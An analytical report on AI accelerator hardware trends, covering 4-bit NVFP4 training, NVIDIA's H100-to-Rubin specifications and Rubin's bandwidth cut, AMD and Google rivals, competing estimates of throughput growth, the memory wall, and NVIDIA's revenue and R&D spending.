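Short experiments don't reliably show which recipe is best. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of recipes kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker recipes often looked better at first. When they put every linear layer in 4 bits, their own recipe diverged on the 8-billion-parameter model after 300 billion tokens. The 160-billion-token comparison ends before 300 billion tokens, and each of its figures comes from a single batch of training data.

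A small excess loss seems to do little harm to the finished model. The 12-billion-parameter model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.62% for the version trained in FP8. It averaged 56.7% on coding tests, against 59.5% for the FP8 version, a gap NVIDIA suspects is noise. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that switching to an 8-bit format after 19 trillion tokens improved the loss but brought no lasting gain on any task.

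Closing a small gap in loss can still take many more training tokens. In NVIDIA's comparison of 8-billion-parameter models, MXFP4's final loss was 2.5% above BF16's and NVFP4's was 1.5% above, and MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4. If each further percentage point required the same proportional increase, NVFP4 would need about 59% more tokens to match BF16. This is a crude extrapolation, but a developer who cares about loss itself should count roughly that many extra tokens against the gain in speed.

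Running a finished model in 4 bits is easier than training one, since there are no gradients to compute. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the 4-bit (NVFP4) version of the Super model scored 51.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, a software-engineering test, compared with 51.8% for the 16-bit (BF16) version. The drop was larger on some tests, such as 1.3 points on ScreenSpot Pro, which tests whether a model can find items on a computer screen.

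### How much faster 4-bit training is in practice

*Dory1.0-4B* (2026) gives a rare measurement of speed for a complete training process. The 4-billion-parameter model was trained on about 4.5 trillion tokens in NVFP4, with a measured speed-up of roughly 20% over BF16.

At peak, Blackwell runs 4-bit multiplications 4 or 6 times as fast as the higher-precision ones they replaced. If they had run four times as fast in this case, a 20% speed-up would mean that the multiplications they replaced had taken up only 22% of the original training time. Matrix multiplication normally takes up most of the training time, so the 4-bit circuits probably ran well below their peak speed, or converting the numbers used up much of the time saved. A larger model with bigger matrices might speed up more.

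The layers that stay in higher precision also matter more on Rubin than they did on Blackwell. Rubin's dense peak is 35 PFLOP/s (35 × 10^15 FLOP/s) in NVFP4 but only 4 in BF16. If 85% of the matrix arithmetic uses NVFP4 and 15% uses BF16, the combined peak is

1 / (0.85/35 + 0.15/4) ≈ 16 PFLOP/s

which is less than half the advertised figure. With those layers in FP8, at 17.5 PFLOP/s, it is about 30. Developers who train on Rubin therefore have a strong reason to avoid 16-bit layers.

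### Specifications from the H100 to Rubin

Rubin's throughput and memory figures below come from NVIDIA's product page as of November 2026. Tom's Hardware describes Rubin's 35 PFLOP/s as 3.5 times Blackwell's throughput, which implies a dense NVFP4 peak of 10 PFLOP/s for the B200. The other Blackwell throughputs follow from that peak and the ratios between formats. These figures are for the chips in NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks. Versions for ordinary servers can be slower. For example, the B300s in the Beam report have a 16-bit peak of 2.25 PFLOP/s.

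| | H100 (2022) | B200 (2024) | B300 (2025) | Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense FP16 (PFLOP/s) | 0.99 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Dense FP8 (PFLOP/s) | 1.98 | 5 | 5 | 17.5 |
| Dense NVFP4 (PFLOP/s) | – | 10 | 15 | 35 |
| Transistors (billion) | 80 | 208 | 208 | 336 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.35 | 8 | 8 | 19.2 |
| Power (W) | 700 | up to 1,200 | up to 1,400 | 2,300 (reported) |

Rubin's power figure of 2,300 watts is unofficial. Tom's Hardware reports a claim by the bank KeyBanc that NVIDIA raised it from 1,800 watts to stay clearly ahead of AMD's rival accelerator. At 2,300 watts, Rubin delivers about 1.7 TFLOP/s per watt in FP16, only 23% more than the H100. At 1,800 watts, it would deliver 2.2.

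NVIDIA also quotes 50 PFLOP/s for Rubin inference, which a footnote identifies as a sparse figure. NVIDIA gets its claimed fivefold gain over Blackwell by dividing this figure by Blackwell's dense 10 PFLOP/s. Compared with the sparse 20 PFLOP/s Dally gives for the B200, the gain is 2.5-fold.

By NVIDIA's description, Rubin's sparsity is easier to use than the A100's. On the A100, developers had to prune a model's weights and then retrain it. Rubin can skip near-zero values while the model runs, including in attention, where the values can't be pruned in advance. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports NVIDIA's claim that most models need no changes. The evidence presented at that talk was NVIDIA's own and included a single hand-picked pair of images.

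### The gain from the H100 to Rubin

As in the previous decade, the size of the gain over these four years depends heavily on the format.

| Comparison | H100 (TFLOP/s) | Rubin (TFLOP/s) | Gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64, ordinary cores | 34 | 33 | 0.97× | 0.99× |
| FP32, ordinary cores | 67 | 130 | 1.9× | 1.18× |
| FP16, dense | 989 | 4,000 | 4.0× | 1.42× |
| FP8, dense | 1,979 | 17,500 | 8.8× | 1.72× |
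| FP8 to NVFP4, dense | 1,979 | 35,000 | 17.7× | 2.05× |

Peak throughput per chip has doubled every year for developers who move from FP8 to NVFP4, but four years of new hardware have brought no gain to simulations that need 64-bit arithmetic on ordinary cores.

For FP16, the transistor counts explain practically the whole gain. Rubin has 4.2 times as many transistors as the H100, from twice as many large dies with 2.1 times as many transistors each. Throughput per transistor actually fell by 4%:

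2 × 2.1 × 0.96 ≈ 4.0

The transistor count per die is approximate. NVIDIA's page lists 12 chips in a Rubin GPU. Eight are memory stacks and two are compute dies, which leaves two others. If the total of 336 billion transistors includes those two, each compute die has somewhat fewer than 168 billion. Even so, the increase per die since the H100 is larger than the 1.6-fold gain in logic density that TSMC claims for its move to 3 nanometres. Part of the increase came with Blackwell, whose dies each have about 104 billion transistors, 30% more than the H100.

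The same gain can also be split into more streaming multiprocessors (SMs) and more arithmetic per SM. Rubin has 224 SMs, 1.7 times the H100's 132, so each Rubin SM does about 2.4 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per second. If each does twice as much per cycle, its clock would have to run at about 2.2 gigahertz, around 19% faster than the H100's.

The FP8-to-NVFP4 gain contains the same two factors for silicon, plus two more:

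2 (dies) × 2.1 (transistors per die) × 2.1 (8-bit arithmetic per transistor) × 2 (half the bits) ≈ 17.7

Each contributes roughly a quarter of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The third factor reflects NVIDIA's shift in priorities toward shorter number formats. FP8 was twice as fast as FP16 on the H100 and Blackwell, but is more than four times as fast on Rubin. NVIDIA says it doubled the work that Rubin's tensor cores do per cycle by making them read longer rows of numbers at once. Since peak 16-bit throughput rose only 1.6-fold from Blackwell to Rubin, most of the extra circuitry evidently went to shorter formats.

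Tensor cores can now finish their work before the rest of the chip does. Attention includes a step called softmax, which turns scores into proportions by computing many exponentials, and tensor cores can't compute those. NVIDIA therefore made each Rubin SM four times as fast as a Blackwell SM at 16-bit exponentials.

Early measurements suggest that peak throughput is a poor predictor of gains in inference. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, tested engineering samples on the language model DeepSeek R1. Rubin did 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the B200 system, while the dense NVFP4 peaks and power figures in the table imply a gain of only 1.8 times. Faster memory, better links between GPUs and new software probably explain the difference. NVIDIA projects a gain of up to tenfold for another model and the most interactive kinds of use.

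### Why NVIDIA lowered Rubin's memory bandwidth

Until September 2026, NVIDIA's product page listed Rubin's memory bandwidth as 22 terabytes a second. It now lists 19.2, a cut of 13%. NVIDIA also lowered the listed speed of NVLink, which connects GPUs to one another, from 3.6 to 3 terabytes a second. TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* uses archived copies of the page to date the edit to between 1 and 11 September. NVIDIA did not announce the change, and its technical article from July still lists 22 terabytes a second for memory bandwidth.

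The likeliest reason for the memory cut is that suppliers couldn't make enough chips at the higher speed. Each stack of HBM4, the memory Rubin uses, has 2,048 data pins, and Rubin has eight stacks, so

bandwidth in TB/s = 8 stacks × 2,048 pins × gigabits per second per pin / 8,000

At the industry standard of 8 gigabits a second per pin, Rubin's HBM4 memory would deliver 16.4 terabytes a second. Reaching 22 terabytes a second requires about 10.7 gigabits a second per pin, and reaching 19.2 requires about 9.4. ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* gives nearly the same pin speeds.

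NVIDIA had raised its target for Rubin's memory bandwidth in stages from the 13 terabytes a second it announced in March 2025. SemiAnalysis attributes the increases to competition with AMD. It had expected the first shipments to run at about 20 terabytes a second because memory makers were struggling. IT之家's *英伟达下调 Rubin GPU 系统 HBM 与 NVLink 带宽，网络带宽提升* points out that a lower requirement lets more of the memory qualify. Wccftech relays a claim that the chips at the bottom of some suppliers' memory stacks were of poor quality.

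TechRadar notes that Samsung began shipping HBM4 at 11.7 gigabits a second in February, which is some evidence against a general failure by suppliers. But NVIDIA needs very large volumes, and one supplier's fastest parts may not be enough. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect* reports a different problem with NVLink, whose electrical signals weren't clean enough at the planned frequency.

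The cut is deeper in NVIDIA's eight-GPU server, where memory capacity fell from 2.3 to 2 terabytes and bandwidth fell from 176 to 130 terabytes a second. That leaves about 250 gigabytes per GPU. Seven of the usual 36-gigabyte stacks would hold 252 gigabytes, so NVIDIA may be disabling one of Rubin's eight stacks. It previously disabled a stack on the 80-gigabyte H100. TechRadar mentions smaller stacks as the other possibility.

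The cut in memory bandwidth to 19.2 terabytes a second didn't change Rubin's peak arithmetic rates in the 72-GPU rack. A program now has to perform about 1,820 NVFP4 operations on each byte it reads to keep the tensor cores busy, up from 1,590 before the cut. A chatbot writing its answer one token at a time performs far fewer operations per byte, so the cut affects that work most. Rubin's memory bandwidth is still 5.7 times the H100's, a larger increase than in its 16-bit arithmetic rate.

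### Rival accelerators from AMD and Google

Rubin's closest competitor is AMD's MI455X, from 2026. AMD previewed the chip's generation in June 2025 with a peak of 40 PFLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic and 20 in 8-bit, about 14% more than Rubin's dense figures. The MI455X has 432 gigabytes of memory at 23.3 terabytes a second, compared with Rubin's 288 and 19.2. AMD reaches that bandwidth with 12 memory stacks running at about 7.6 gigabits a second per pin, below the memory standard's maximum, so the chip doesn't need exceptionally fast memory.

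These are peak figures from the vendors, and a developer's software may use one chip much better than the other. Hardwareluxx expects NVIDIA to keep a considerable lead as a complete platform. Del Sozzo and colleagues, whose data end in 2025, found that AMD and Intel were narrowing the performance gap, but not enough to shift the market much.

Google's Ironwood, announced in April 2025, is a tensor processing unit (TPU), a chip designed specifically for neural networks. Its peak 8-bit throughput is 4.6 PFLOP/s, close to the B200's 5 and about a quarter of Rubin's 17.5. It has 192 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of about 7.4 terabytes per second. Google connects up to 9,216 Ironwood chips in one system, so it relies less on the speed of each chip.

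AMD and Google reached similar peak throughput without NVIDIA's designs, which suggests that any well-funded designer could have achieved much of the recent gain. All three companies use HBM and TSMC's processes, and have moved to shorter number formats.

### Rubin Ultra and Feynman

NVIDIA's next product is Rubin Ultra, due in the second half of 2027. When NVIDIA announced it in 2025, the company planned four compute dies, 16 memory stacks totaling a terabyte, and 100 PFLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic. That is twice Rubin's headline 50 PFLOP/s, using twice as many dies.

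According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*, reports in June 2026 said that NVIDIA had dropped Rubin Ultra's four-die design because it was too hard to manufacture. NVIDIA was also reportedly testing versions with as little as 192 gigabytes of memory, because it might not get enough. SemiAnalysis reported that the rack for Rubin Ultra had been delayed to 2028. NVIDIA answered "Our roadmap is intact" without addressing the delay directly.

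If Rubin Ultra ships with two dies, most of the promised doubling will have to come from something other than extra dies, and NVIDIA plans no new manufacturing process for the chip. The next architecture, Feynman, is planned for 2028.

### Why number formats can't keep halving

Training has gone from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit, 8-bit and now 4-bit ones. The number of bits can be halved only twice more, first to 2 bits, which can represent four values (a sign and two magnitudes), and then to 1 bit, which can represent two.

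The experiments with NVFP4 suggest that 4 bits is near the lower limit for training. At that length, developers have to add shared scales, random rounding and transforms, and the larger models still diverge unless some layers stay in a longer format. Agrusa and colleagues suspect that those layers need numbers that 4 bits can't represent, even if rounding errors are reduced. Finished models tolerate short formats better than models in training, so a 2-bit format might be of some use in inference first.

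Each further halving of the bits per number would also bring a smaller gain. An 8-bit scale for every 16 numbers adds half a bit to each, so going from 4 bits to 2 would cut memory traffic from 4.5 bits per number to 2.5, a factor of 1.8. Layers kept in longer formats would limit the gain in arithmetic speed. On a hypothetical Rubin with a 2-bit peak of 70 PFLOP/s and 15% of the work still in FP8, the combined peak would rise from 30 to 48 PFLOP/s, a factor of 1.6 instead of 2.

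Designers can still raise throughput within a number format, as NVIDIA did with 4-bit arithmetic on the B300 and 8-bit arithmetic on Rubin. But each of those gains used silicon that could have served another purpose, and designers can reassign the same silicon only once. Without the move to shorter number formats, Rubin's 17.7-fold gain over the H100 would have been 8.8-fold, or 1.72 times a year.

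## 2022 to 2026: how fast throughput has risen, and its share of compute growth

A growth rate calculated from two accelerators depends on which two. In dense 16-bit arithmetic, peak throughput rose 51% a year from the V100 to the H100 and 42% a year from the H100 to Rubin. Researchers therefore fit a trend to many chips at once. They usually assume that throughput grows by the same percentage every year, so that its logarithm follows a straight line:

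ln(throughput) = a + b × year

The slope b gives the yearly growth rate, e^b − 1, and the doubling time, 0.693 / b. For example, a slope of 0.484 means growth of 62% a year and a doubling every 1.43 years. The result depends on which chips the researchers include and which of each chip's several peak figures they use.

### The main estimates

An early Epoch AI study of 470 NVIDIA, AMD and Intel GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 found that FP32 throughput per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. Jensen Huang had claimed a 25-fold improvement every five years, which implies a doubling every 1.1 years, but Epoch AI judged that this strongly overstated progress across the whole market. Epoch AI's 2023 study of 47 machine learning accelerators found that FP32 throughput doubled every 2.3 years. It more recently estimated that 16-bit throughput grows 36% a year, which is also a doubling every 2.3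 years.

Del Sozzo and colleagues, at the research group MIT FutureTech, get much higher rates from 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. They also fit a trend to the best GPU of each year, which they define as the one with the highest average peak performance across 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic.

| Source | Chips | Measure | Doubling time (years) | Growth per year |
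|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, early study | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | FP32 per dollar | 2.46 (2.24–2.72) | 33% |
| Epoch AI, early study | 57 best-value GPUs, 2006–2021 | FP32 per dollar | 2.95 (2.54–3.52) | 26% |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | machine-learning accelerators, 2010–2023 | FP32 | 2.3 (2.1–2.6) | 35% |
| Epoch AI, recent | accelerators from many makers | FP16 | 2.3 | 36% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | FP16, dense | 1.43 | 62% |
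| Del Sozzo and colleagues | best NVIDIA GPU of each year, 2007–2025 | FP16, dense | 1.32 | 69% |

The disagreement makes a large difference over ten years. Growth of 36% a year multiplies throughput by about 22, while growth of 69% a year multiplies it by about 190.

Epoch AI's estimate has stayed at about 2.3 years (its early study got 2.31 for throughput alone), but its datasets share many chips, so the estimates don't independently confirm each other. The MIT sample is also effectively smaller than its chip count, because it separately counts five versions of the K20 and six of the K40, which are variations on the same design. Epoch AI's early study treated two of those K40s as one product.

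### Why the estimates differ

One difference is that Epoch AI includes gaming and workstation cards, as well as accelerators from AMD, Intel, Google, Huawei and others. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this gives seldom-used hardware as much weight as the GPUs that most AI developers use. But including AMD's best data-centre GPUs can't explain Epoch AI's lower rate, because they improved faster than NVIDIA's. By the MIT group's own comparison, NVIDIA's best GPU had 5.1 times the 16-bit throughput of AMD's in 2017, but AMD's was 12% ahead in 2025.

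The treatment of tensor cores probably matters more. Epoch AI puts ordinary 16-bit arithmetic and tensor-core arithmetic in separate series, while Del Sozzo and colleagues use whichever figure is higher. In Epoch AI's data, the P100 of April 2016 reaches 21 TFLOP/s in FP16. The H100 of September 2022 reaches 130 TFLOP/s on its ordinary cores and 990 on its tensor cores. Growth from the P100 to the H100 is therefore about 33% a year using the H100's ordinary-core figure and 82% using its tensor-core figure.

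Epoch AI's two series aren't cleanly separated either. The B200 appears in both with the same figure, 2.2 PFLOP/s, which only its tensor cores can reach. If the 36% estimate includes tensor-core figures like this one, a series limited to ordinary cores would probably show slower growth.

Del Sozzo and colleagues defend their single series by arguing that chip area used for ordinary cores can't be used for tensor cores. For instance, NVIDIA left most of the 64-bit hardware out of the B300, which freed space for tensor cores. The argument is a good one, since someone training a neural network in 2017 could get several times as much 16-bit arithmetic from a V100 as from a P100.

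However, a single trend line spreads that one jump over 18 years. Splitting the period at the point when tensor cores arrived gives a different result.

| Period | Chips | 16-bit gain | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2016 | C870 to P100 | 61× | 58% |
| 2016–2017 | P100 to V100 | 5.9× | 490% |
| 2017–2025 | V100 to B300 | 18× | 44% |
| 2007–2025 | C870 to B300 | about 6,400× | 63% |

The first row includes a factor of 2 from the switch to 16-bit numbers with the P100. Without that factor, growth to 2016 was 46% a year. The last row is below the fitted 69% because it uses only the first and last chips, while the fit uses all 18.

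NVIDIA's best chips improved by roughly 45% a year both before and after the move to 16-bit tensor arithmetic, which added a large one-off gain. The MIT estimate of 69% is a fair summary of annual throughput growth from 2007 to 2025, but 44% is a better figure for the period since 2017 and is much closer to Epoch AI's 36%.

### Throughput per dollar and per watt

The best chips also became more expensive and used more power. Del Sozzo and colleagues fit the same kind of trend to each specification.

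| Best NVIDIA GPU of each year | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 throughput | 68.7% | 1.32 |
| Memory capacity | 29.8% | 2.66 |
| Memory bandwidth | 29.6% | 2.68 |
| Launch price | 22.7% | 3.39 |
| Power | 8.6% | 8.45 |

Throughput rose 68.7% a year and price rose 22.7%, so throughput per dollar rose about 37% a year (1.687 / 1.227 ≈ 1.375). The rate for NVIDIA's whole data-centre range is slightly higher, at 41%, because prices rose more slowly for ordinary models than for the best ones. Neither rate is adjusted for inflation.

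The two groups of researchers disagree much less about growth in throughput per dollar. In FP32, Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT put growth in throughput at 51% a year and cite 28% from Epoch AI, but the per-dollar figures are 31% and 30%. In FP16, the gap is 26 percentage points for throughput and 11 for throughput per dollar. Part of the faster growth in the MIT data therefore comes from NVIDIA selling larger and more expensive products.

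Prices are the weakest data here. NVIDIA usually doesn't announce official prices for its top accelerators, and Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave about a third of their GPUs out of the per-dollar analysis. The highest launch price in their data is $55,000, while the highest NVIDIA price in Epoch AI's sales data is $43,000, for the B300. In Epoch AI's data, the A100 is priced at $12,000 and the B200 at $37,000. At those prices, 16-bit throughput per dollar rose 2.6-fold from the A100 to the B200, or 27% a year between 2020 and 2024, well below the long-run trend.

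The fitted trend for power also understates recent growth. A standard plug-in card can draw only about 300 watts, and 60 of the 102 GPUs in the MIT data use between 200 and 300. NVIDIA's top accelerators have since moved to special boards with larger power supplies. From the V100 to the B300, which Del Sozzo and colleagues list at 1,100 watts, their power rose about 18% a year, twice the fitted rate.

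Over the whole period, FP16 throughput per watt for the best chips rose 55% a year. If Rubin uses 2,300 watts, as reported, it rose only about 5% a year from the H100 to Rubin. At that rate, a data centre with a fixed power supply would have gained very little 16-bit throughput from four years of new hardware, but much more in 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic.

### The memory wall

Memory bandwidth has grown less than half as fast as peak throughput. As a simple model,

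usable throughput = the smaller of peak throughput and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

where operations per byte is the amount of arithmetic a job does on each byte it reads from memory. A job with 100 operations per byte can use 335 TFLOP/s of an H100, about a third of the chip's 16-bit peak. Suppose accelerators then improve for five years at the MIT rates for the best chips. Peak throughput rises 13.7-fold, but bandwidth rises only 3.7-fold, so the job can use just 9% of the new peak. Engineers call this growing gap the memory wall.

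Over the same five years, the price of an accelerator rises 2.8-fold, so throughput per dollar for a job limited entirely by memory bandwidth rises by only 31%, or 5.6% a year. At that rate, it would take almost 13 years to double, compared with a little over two years for a job that can use the full 16-bit peak.

Epoch AI's 2023 study found a similar gap across a wider range of chips. Memory bandwidth doubled about every four years, while FP32 throughput doubled every 2.3 years.

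Developers can keep memory from limiting a chip's speed by reusing each number they load. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ FLOP and moves about 3n² numbers to or from memory, so the FLOP per number moved is about 2n/3, which grows with matrix size. In 16-bit arithmetic, an H100 must do about 590 FLOP per number to stay busy. That requires matrices of roughly 900 × 900, and training usually involves larger ones. A chatbot answering one user doesn't reuse its weights like this, but an operator can process many users' requests together so that the chip uses each weight it loads for all of them.

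Shorter number formats also help, because each byte holds more numbers. The table gives the work a chip needs to reach its dense peak. It uses 4.5 bits per NVFP4 number to include the shared scales.

| Accelerator and format | Operations per byte | Operations per number |
|---|---|---|
| P100, FP16 | 29 | 59 |
| V100, FP16 | 139 | 278 |
| H100, FP16 | 295 | 590 |
| H100, FP8 | 591 | 591 |
| B300, NVFP4 | 1,875 | 1,055 |
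| Rubin, FP16 | 208 | 417 |
| Rubin, NVFP4 | 1,823 | 1,025 |

The requirement per number rose tenfold from the P100 to the H100. It then fell in 16-bit arithmetic with Rubin, whose memory bandwidth grew faster than its 16-bit throughput. For a developer who moved from FP8 to NVFP4, the requirement per byte tripled, but the requirement per number rose by only about 70%.

The MIT data end in 2025, so they don't include Rubin's improvement. Del Sozzo and colleagues expect the gap between arithmetic and memory to widen, partly because of a shortage of memory chips. The cut to Rubin's bandwidth is consistent with that expectation.

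### What drove the growth in training compute

Faster chips are only one reason that training runs have grown. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how much throughput per chip, the number of chips and the length of training had each contributed since 2018. It fitted a separate trend to each, using models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out, and estimated the uncertainty by repeating the fits on 500 random resamples of the models.

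Logarithms divide the growth among the three factors, as they did for Dally's thousandfold gain. For throughput per chip:

ln 1.41 / (ln 1.41 + ln 1.69 + ln 1.53) = 0.344 / 1.294 ≈ 27%

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth | Share across that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 27% | 24–29% |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 41% | 35–46% |
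| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 33% | 27–38% |

The last column is a rough calculation that changes one factor at a time and holds the other two at their median.

The three median rates multiply to 3.65, but training compute grew 4.17-fold a year. Epoch AI attributes the difference to missing data, since developers often disclose only some of the three quantities. For models with data on all three, the product grew 4.27-fold a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from 4.17.

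Rising utilisation may explain a little of the difference. Across the 22 models for which Epoch AI had estimates, utilisation rose about 1.1-fold a year (90% interval: 1.0 to 1.2), which would account for about 7% of the total growth. The sample is small, but the rise is some evidence that the memory wall wasn't yet holding back the largest training runs, since a tightening memory limit should have made utilisation fall.

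The results changed only modestly when Epoch AI varied its method. When it used the top five models instead of the top ten, the number of chips accounted for 48% of the growth instead of 40%. Starting in 2017 instead of 2018 raised the growth of throughput per chip from 1.4 to 1.6 times a year, probably because some developers in 2017 were still using GPUs without tensor cores, so the earlier start captures more of the one-off gain from adopting them. With the other two rates unchanged, throughput per chip would then account for about 33% of the growth.

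Epoch AI's figure of 1.41 is also close to 1.44, the factor by which NVIDIA's best chips improved each year from the V100 to the B300. The two figures needn't match exactly, because developers take time to adopt new chips and some use Google's.

A factor's share of growth in training compute depends on how fast the other factors grow. Training time can't keep rising by half every year for long, because after five more years a run that took four months would take almost three years. If training time stopped rising and the other two rates held, total growth would slow to 2.4-fold a year, and throughput per chip would account for 40% of it, even though chips would be improving no faster than before.

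### Growth in the world's total AI compute

Epoch AI estimates that the total computing capacity of the world's AI chips has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1). It infers chip sales from company accounts and analysts' reports, then converts them into H100 equivalents. The conversion rates for NVIDIA's chips match their peak throughput in dense 8-bit arithmetic, so the estimate leaves out the extra gain from 4-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA's chips make up over 60% of the total, and most of the rest are Google's and Amazon's.

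The computing power used in the largest training runs, measured as the number of chips multiplied by their throughput, has grown more slowly than the world's total capacity, by 2.4-fold a year against 3.3-fold. The total compute used in those runs has grown by 4.2-fold a year, but that figure includes longer training. The comparison with total capacity is rough because one trend starts in 2018 and the other in 2022.

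Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA sold about 221,000 AI accelerators in the third quarter of 2022, nearly all of them A100s, and about 1.03 million in the third quarter of 2025, most of them B200s and B300s. The number sold rose 4.7-fold and their average throughput rose 6.9-fold, so the total throughput sold rose 32-fold. On a logarithmic scale, better accelerators account for 56% of that growth, about twice their share of the growth in frontier training compute since 2018.

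The share depends heavily on the end date, because NVIDIA's customers switch chip generations in bursts. If the comparison stops in the third quarter of 2024, before Blackwell, better accelerators account for only 35% of compute growth.

### Does a second die make a chip better?

In these shares, each B200 counts as one accelerator that is much faster than an H100. But most of its gain in 16-bit throughput comes from its second die, so the buyer is getting more silicon as well as better technology.

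Del Sozzo and colleagues count every multi-die product as a single GPU, even the K80, which programs had to treat as two. This raises the measured rate of progress. From the V100 to the B300, the throughput of NVIDIA's best accelerators rose by 44% a year, but throughput per die rose by only 32% a year.

The table divides the same NVIDIA sales by accelerator, die, watt and dollar, using Epoch AI's estimates of sales, power and prices for the third quarters of 2022 and 2025. Total throughput rises 32-fold in every row.

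| Unit | Growth in units sold | Growth in throughput per unit | Share from better units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | 4.7× | 6.9× | 56% |
| Die | 8.7× | 3.7× | 38% |
| Watt of rated power | 14.1× | 2.3× | 24% |
| Dollar | 14.4× | 2.2× | 23% |

Better hardware accounts for between about a quarter and more than half of the growth, depending on the unit. The dollar row is the least certain because Epoch AI assigns one price to each model.

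The year to the third quarter of 2025 is an extreme case. NVIDIA sold 3% fewer accelerators than a year earlier, but their combined throughput was 2.9 times as high. If we count accelerators, better chips account for all of the growth in throughput. But customers spent 71% more, at Epoch AI's prices, and received 80% more dies. Some of the fall in units came from lower sales of the H20, a slower chip NVIDIA made for China. Excluding the H20, unit sales rose by 28%.

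A B200 is still a better purchase than H100s with the same total throughput. According to Epoch AI's figures, it does the work of about 2.5 H100s for the price of 1.5, and it uses 1,200 watts, while 2.5 H100s would use about 1,770. Throughput therefore rises about 1.7-fold per dollar, compared with 2.5-fold per chip.

A similar problem arises when developers choose a more expensive chip from the same generation. Epoch AI's early study found that throughput per dollar doubled every 2.07 years for GPUs used in machine learning, faster than for GPUs in general. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and Epoch AI suspected that part of it came from laboratories spending more to get top GPUs.

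The choice of unit doesn't affect estimates of how much compute a training run will use, because the number of units times the throughput per unit is the same either way. It does matter when someone uses the 27% share from Epoch AI's decomposition to judge how much of the growth came from technology and how much from spending. Most of the training runs in that analysis probably used single-die chips, so the choice will matter more for runs on Blackwell and Rubin.

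### Will the trend continue?

Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that throughput will keep rising at the rates they measured. They argue that many of the gains came from short-term solutions, such as shorter number formats and multi-die GPUs, which may soon bring diminishing returns. They also note that their 69% growth rate is only a little below that of Intel's desktop processor performance in the late 1990s. That earlier growth slowed once Dennard scaling ended.

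Their main series stays in 16 bits after 2016, so their concern about number formats doesn't apply to it directly. That concern applies more to developers who have moved to 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic and gained more than the FP16 trend suggests. The concern about extra dies does apply to the series, since the B200 and B300 each have two dies.

One reason to expect throughput to keep rising is its long record. Epoch AI's 2023 study describes FP32 growth as regular over nearly two decades, even though clock rates stopped rising quickly in that period and designers had to find other ways to add throughput. But the large gain from tensor cores is hard to repeat, and a steady FP32 trend doesn't imply that 69% growth in 16-bit arithmetic can last.

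NVIDIA's newest product, Rubin, gives some support to each side. Its 16-bit peak of 4 PFLOP/s is 60% above the B300's, close to the MIT trend for a single year. However, the B300 was no faster than the B200 in 16-bit arithmetic, so the gain averaged only 26% a year over two years.

If the 16-bit peak of accelerators grew 36% a year from Rubin's level, it would reach about 14 PFLOP/s by 2030, while growth of 69% a year would bring it to 32 PFLOP/s. The higher figure is physically possible. Throughput per die has risen about 36% a year from the V100 to Rubin, and at that rate a single die would reach almost 7 PFLOP/s in 2030. Five such dies in one package would be enough, and TSMC plans packages with room for about ten by 2028.

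But a package with five dies would need about 5,750 watts if each die and its share of the memory used as much power as in Rubin. NVIDIA has also reportedly dropped a four-die design for Rubin Ultra because it was too hard to manufacture. It is therefore more reasonable to expect 16-bit throughput per accelerator to grow by around 35% to 45% a year than by the MIT group's 69%, and the upper part of that range probably requires more silicon in each package.

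## 2023 to 2026: who pays for the improvements

In the decade before 2017, NVIDIA's revenue came mainly from gamers, and much of TSMC's came from phone buyers. AI has since almost completely replaced gaming as NVIDIA's source of revenue. Data centres brought in 93% of its revenue in the quarter ending in October 2026, up from 12% in the year to January 2017.

### NVIDIA's revenue and research spending

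Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of making the products. NVIDIA pays for R&D out of it. NVIDIA's fiscal years end in late January, so fiscal 2026 covers most of calendar 2025. Fiscal 2023 revenue is from NVIDIA (2023), and the first half of fiscal 2027 is from NVIDIA (2026).

| Period | Revenue ($ billion) | Gross margin | R&D ($ billion) | R&D as a share of revenue |
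|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 | 27.0 | 56.9% | 7.3 | 27.2% |
| Fiscal 2024 | 60.9 | 72.7% | 8.7 | 14.2% |
| Fiscal 2025 | 130.5 | 75.0% | 12.9 | 9.9% |
| Fiscal 2026 | 215.9 | 71.1% | 18.5 | 8.6% |
| Fiscal 2027, first half | 177.8 | 75.0% | 13.4 | 7.5% |

From fiscal 2023 to fiscal 2026, revenue grew eightfold and R&D spending grew 2.5-fold. A smaller share of what customers pay now goes to R&D, but R&D spending has risen every year.

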